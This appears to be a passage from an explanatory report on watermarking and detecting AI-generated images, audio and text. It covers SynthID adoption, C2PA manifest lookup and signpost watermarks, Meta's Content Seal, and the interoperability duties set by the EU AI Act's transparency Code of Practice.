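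A negative result can still be informative if the miss rate is known. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector for OpenAI's new text watermark catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages (a token is a word or part of one), with a target of 1 percent false positives. Suppose ChatGPT wrote half of 1,000 passages and people wrote the rest. The detector would miss 100 of ChatGPT's passages and correctly clear 495 human ones, so a passage with no detected mark would have about a one-in-six chance of being ChatGPT's. If someone changed a quarter of the words in each ChatGPT passage and detection fell to 17 percent, that chance would be about 46 percent, close to the 50 percent chance before the test.

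A detector could also return "cannot tell" instead of a yes or no. Gowal and colleagues describe a method that compares a picture's score with scores from two reference sets, one of marked pictures and one of unmarked ones. If the score could plausibly come from either set, the software can abstain. When the marked set includes damaged copies, a heavily cropped marked picture is more likely to get "cannot tell" than a misleading "no".

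OpenAI is cautious about positive results too. They mean only that its tools generated or exported the file.

### Watermark detectors and classifiers

Some detection services use a classifier instead of looking for a watermark. A classifier is software that has learned from examples to guess whether AI made a picture, using traces that generators leave by accident. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* reports that Google's new commercial service looks for pixel-level artefacts, noise patterns and spectral anomalies (unusual mixtures of fine and coarse detail). Google is testing the service with partners including Shutterstock, Snap and Canva, and says it covers images from other companies' popular models as well as its own. The service may also read SynthID in Google's images, but it cannot use a watermark to identify pictures from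 generators that don't add one.

Classifiers can therefore detect output from generators whose makers refuse to cooperate, which watermark detectors can't do. But they are generally less reliable and often cannot identify which system made a picture. They may also get worse as generators improve and leave fewer traces. A demonstration version of Nvidia's video classifier gave the EBU mixed results. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the EU's Code leaves such tools optional because they are not yet mature enough. Srinivasan doubts that even a 1 percent false-positive rate is good enough for many uses.

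## Whether one system can find another's mark: interoperability

Most watermark detectors recognise only their own company's marks. Fact-checkers therefore have to upload a suspicious picture by hand to one AI provider's system after another, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry.

Companies use "interoperability" to describe several remedies for this. They can share a watermark, so that one kind of detector reads everyone's marks. They can keep separate watermarks but share a way to identify which one a picture contains, so that software can run the right detector. Or they can share a format and a lookup method for the records that watermarks lead to, so that any program with the identifier can fetch and display the record.

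A system can read another's watermark without being able to interpret all of it. ImmoStory, a company that makes AI property videos, marks them with Meta's public Video Seal model. Anyone can read the 256 bits with Meta's published detector, but 192 of them are an identifier that can be interpreted only with ImmoStory's records.

### C2PA's lookup system

The C2PA has concentrated on shared records. Its soft bindings connect a picture to a manifest that a website has stripped, and C2PA's specification sets out a standard way to make the connection:

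1. The viewer's software reads the watermark with the right detector and obtains a value, such as an identifier.
2. It sends a lookup service that value and the watermark's name, taken from the C2PA's list of approved algorithms.
3. The service returns the identifiers of any matching manifests, up to ten unless the software asks for a different number.
4. The software requests the manifest it wants and displays it.

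The software can also upload the whole picture and let the service find the match. A company can then keep its detector private, but the viewer has to share the file.

The lookup also helps with some kinds of tampering. If a forger replaces a photographer's manifest with his own, the watermark still leads to the original one, and software can compare the two. A forger who copies the watermark into a different picture is harder to catch. The specification suggests storing a fingerprint, a compact description calculated from the picture, in the manifest and checking it against the picture being viewed. Software could then make the comparison that viewers otherwise have to make by eye. If the forger destroys the original mark and adds a new one, the lookup returns the forger's manifest, and the viewer has to notice who signed it.

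C2PA's approved list grew from 28 entries in May 2026 to 57 by 4 November. Nine of the 57 were for fingerprints. The May list included Digimarc Validate (entry 1), three TrustMark variants (4, 5 and 13), Steg.AI (7) and IMATAG (14). By November, Adobe had added another TrustMark variant (55) and separate watermarks for audio and video.

Neither version includes SynthID or any entry from Meta, although three other companies, including ImmoStory, have registered their uses of Meta's open models. Google is absent because the list covers marks that lead to manifests, and Google uses SynthID mainly as a label that needs no record.

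Listing a watermark does not make its detector public. A typical entry gives the mark's name, the media it works on, a contact address and a web page. Digimarc's entry links to a product page, and Steg.AI's links to the 2019 research paper. A listed system also may not be ready for use. DeepMark, an audio company with entry 40, warns that its service is a demonstration and that no trust authority will validate the service's signatures.

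A program that can read a listed mark may still lack the address of the service that looks up the mark's value. Only nine of the 57 entries include such an address, and none of those nine belongs to Digimarc, Adobe, IMATAG or Steg.AI, so software developers have to get the missing addresses some other way. The C2PA specification describes a possible directory that would connect each watermark to the right store of manifests, which would fill this gap if someone ran one.

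### Adobe and Digimarc's demonstration

The lookup starts from a watermark that the software has already read. To find out which detector to run in the first place, Adobe and Digimarc used a signpost watermark, a second and openly readable mark that says which company's watermark is also present. They demonstrated it in 2025. As the Content Authenticity Initiative describes the process, a picture marked by Digimarc would go through these steps:

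1. The creator attaches Content Credentials to the picture and adds a Digimarc watermark with an identifier that leads to them.
2. The creator's software also adds a TrustMark watermark as the signpost. Its payload is the other mark's number on the C2PA's list, which for Digimarc is 1.
3. A social network strips the credentials from the file, but both watermarks stay in the pixels.
4. A viewer's browser extension runs TrustMark's open detector and finds the number.
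5. The extension loads the reader for Digimarc's mark and obtains the identifier.
6. It uses the identifier to fetch the credentials from the company that holds them, and displays them to the viewer.

The companies tested this with Digimarc's and Adobe's browser extensions, and a person with either one could see credentials from both companies. Neither company had to give up its own watermark.

The demonstration was by two firms that had agreed to cooperate, and it does not show how often the process would work on pictures that have circulated for months. Both the signpost and the main mark have to survive. The Content Authenticity Initiative recommends TrustMark's most robust error correction for signposts, but even that could not repair the average damage from geometric changes in Google's comparison. Digimarc's patented alignment signal is meant to cope with such changes, so a rotated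 copy could have a readable Digimarc mark and an unreadable signpost. If Digimarc's mark survives in 90 of 100 copies and the signpost in 70, the full process works for at most 70 copies, and for only 60 if no copy loses both. An extension could try Digimarc's reader even when it finds no signpost, but signposts are supposed to make trying every reader unnecessary.

The viewer still needs Digimarc's reader. An open signpost can show that a proprietary mark is present and whose it is, but the viewer couldn't read the mark if Digimarc withdrew its reader or refused to license it to the extension's developer.

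Signposts also depend on stable numbering, and the numbering in the C2PA's list has already changed. In May, numbers 8 and 9 belonged to two image watermarks from a company called Trufo. By November, number 8 belonged to a different Trufo watermark and number 9 to a Trufo fingerprint. Any signpost written with the old numbers would now direct software to the wrong tool. Anyone can also deliberately write a false number with TrustMark's public encoder, though this would usually cause a wasted search rather than a false match.

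SynthID has no number on the list, so this kind of signpost can't point to it. Google could fix that by registering SynthID, but viewers' software would still need access to a SynthID detector.

### Other companies adopt SynthID

Google has instead encouraged other AI companies to use its watermark. Nvidia signed up in 2025 and marks the output of its Cosmos models, which generate simulated scenes. On 19 May, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. It extended the mark to supported audio on 31 July. OpenAI was the first major rival of Google to use SynthID, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*. The voice-generation company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao joined at the same time as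 OpenAI, and by July Google was also naming Apple as a partner, according to Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026).

Tarre (2026) reported in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio by May 2026. A year earlier, its figure was 10 billion items. Google published the new total on the day OpenAI announced its adoption of SynthID, so the total can include little or nothing from OpenAI. It mostly reflects the output of Google's own tools and is weak evidence of how widely other companies use SynthID. Google (2026) acknowledged in its account of the announcement that checking works at scale only if more partners mark their content.

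Companies can use the same watermark without sharing a tool to check for it. OpenAI and Google both used SynthID, but at launch OpenAI's public checking page covered only content that OpenAI had generated, so a viewer could not rely on it to check a SynthID-marked picture from Gemini. Because SynthID's payload can distinguish one customer from another, a detector can separate OpenAI's images from Google's, and each company can choose to report only its own.

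A company has a sensible reason for this restriction: OpenAI can vouch for what its own systems produced but has much less basis for vouching for Google's. But the restriction removes most of what the public would gain from a common mark. OpenAI said in May that it hoped to support checking across platforms in the following months. In September, PPC Land still described detection across different watermarking schemes as unbuilt.

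Not every large developer has adopted SynthID. PPC Land reports that Anthropic introduced its own text watermark in August 2026, although *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (Hof, 2026) lists Anthropic among SynthID's users.

### Meta keeps Content Seal

Meta introduced its own system, Content Seal, in July 2026, and Engadget found that it was compatible with neither SynthID nor C2PA Content Credentials. The Verge's *Meta made its own AI detection system* argued that Meta should have used Google's system instead, and said Content Seal sounded like a less accessible and less reliable version of SynthID. The complaint about access is fair, since Google offers SynthID checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome, while Meta has a separate web page. The Reuters cropping test supports the criticism of Content Seal's reliability, but nobody ran SynthID through the same test.

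Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, had already complained that Meta was applying watermarks inconsistently to its own AI content. A proprietary mark means that outsiders need another tool to check whether Meta has kept its promises, though it does not make consistent watermarking any harder.

In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's public policy chief for Europe, called the Content Seal detector a "research demo", promised to keep Meta's approach interoperable and warned against overwhelming people with more and more labels. He did not explain why Meta had passed over SynthID. Plausible reasons include its own large watermarking research programme and a reluctance to depend on a competitor. Those would be good reasons for a separate watermark, but they don't justify a separate checking page, which adds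 to the confusion Reinisch warned about.

### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in their output and make it detectable as AI-made. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and "interoperable" as far as is technically possible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. The European Commission confirms that the rule took effect on 2 August 2026, with a grace period for systems already on the market that ended on 2 December. PPC Land puts the maximum penalty at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

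The Article does not define "interoperable" or require free detection. The more specific commitments come from the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published on 10 June 2026. In the Code, the European Commission generally expects signatories to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio and video, and to offer free detection. Signatories must also tell outsiders how to connect to their detectors. By 2 February 2027 they have to adopt at least one of these solutions:

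- a standard public interface that passes a request to the relevant companies' detectors and returns results that any compatible program can interpret;
- a publicly readable signpost, or a similar mechanism, that shows which detector to use;
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories and open to any other signatory;
- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability.

This list does not require companies to use the same watermark. The chosen solution must not weaken the other watermarks in the content and must include safeguards against misuse.

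The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with a binding law. The European Commission has judged it adequate for that purpose, while companies that choose another way have to convince national authorities individually. By 18 November, the Code had 266 signatories (European Commission, 2026). Of these, 103 had signed Section 1, which is for AI providers but also open to suppliers of marking tools. The table compares the Section 1 signatories with the C2PA's list.

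| Company | Its watermarks' numbers on the C2PA list | Signed Section 1 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Digimarc | 1 | No |
| Adobe | 4, 5, 13, 52, 53, 55 | No |
| Steg.AI | 7 | No |
| IMATAG | 14 | No |
| Microsoft | 19, 20 | Yes |
| Google | None | Yes |
| Meta | None | Yes |
| OpenAI | None | Yes |

Microsoft is the only company in the table that appears in both places. The split largely follows what the companies do. Digimarc and the other specialists mainly sell identifiers, so they have no large generator of their own that must comply with Article 50. Digimarc nevertheless contributed to the Code and co-chairs the C2PA's watermarking task force, according to *Making Generative AI Safer* (Guinard and Rodriguez, 2026). Adobe does offer image generators but has not signed Section 1, so it has to show by other means that they comply. Among SynthID's adopters, Apple, Nvidia, ElevenLabs and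 Kakao have not signed it either.

Google tried to weaken the Code's interoperability rules before signing. In its response to the second draft, now in Germany's public lobby register, Google asked the drafters to remove the requirement for a publicly readable watermark and the duties to cooperate on a common detection interface and on shared repositories of information about watermarks and detectors. It argued that the draft put interoperability ahead of robustness, security and trade secrets. It also proposed dropping the requirement for free detection tools or making it voluntary. The final Code keeps free detection but makes the signpost only one of several options.

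The security argument is stronger against a common interface than against a signpost. A common interface would let attackers test their attacks on every detector at once, while a signpost does not have to reveal how the main watermark works.

PPC Land reports that Google points to its SynthID partnerships as its way of meeting the February deadline. Partnerships alone would probably not be enough, because the Code's shared-detector option requires a detector that covers all the participating companies' output, admits any signatory and works with other detection systems. Companies that all use SynthID but run separate checking pages would not meet those requirements.

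### One supplier or many detectors

Hof imagines a hundred companies hosting the same open AI model, each with its own watermarking key. A person who finds a passage online might have to check it with a hundred detectors. Hof thinks hundreds of companies probably do host open models, and each decides whether to switch watermarking on.

Running many detectors also produces more false alarms. If each of a hundred detectors has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and their errors are independent, an unmarked item has about a 9.5 percent chance of setting off at least one. To keep the combined rate near 0.1 percent, each detector's false-positive rate would have to be about a hundred times lower, which would make it miss more damaged marks. Checking a million pictures would also take a hundred million detector runs. A readable signpost would avoid most of these problems by directing each picture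 to a single detector. A common interface would save people time, but it would not reduce computing unless it had some way to narrow the search, and it could send a sensitive picture to a hundred companies.

Using one supplier's watermark everywhere would solve these problems but create others. A successful attack on SynthID might then work on pictures from every large generator. Hof describes a similar risk for text, where anyone who obtains a secret watermarking key can remove the mark and add it to human writing, so a leak would damage trust in every passage marked with that key. Partners could limit the harm by using separate keys, but they would still depend on Google to maintain the technology and offer acceptable terms. Google's rivals might also hesitate to let it process the files their users want checked.

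The Code gives some protection if a supplier stops supporting its detector. A signatory that retires a detector must replace it with one that works at least as well and still reads the old marks. If it developed the detector itself and no longer provides any detector, it must give the detector to the authorities under confidentiality safeguards. Regulators could then still check old content, but the public might not be able to.

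A few watermarks behind a common interface seems better than either extreme. Small companies that host open models are unlikely to build good watermarks, so they would do better to adopt an existing one and its detector. Large developers can keep separate marks so that one successful attack does not defeat them all. With five detectors at the same error rate, the chance of a false alarm would be about 0.5 percent, which is much easier to correct with stricter thresholds. A common interface would require Google, Meta and OpenAI to accept each other's detection requests or run a detector together, and the February deadline gives them a reason to do so.

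Even then, a tool built to satisfy the Code might not find Digimarc's marks, because the Code is about recognising AI-made content and Digimarc's customers also mark genuine photographs. The tool could show a viewer that Google's AI had made or changed the picture of the flooded street, but find nothing in the news agency's photograph. To reach the agency's record, it would also have to support the C2PA's lookup and include a reader for Digimarc's watermark.
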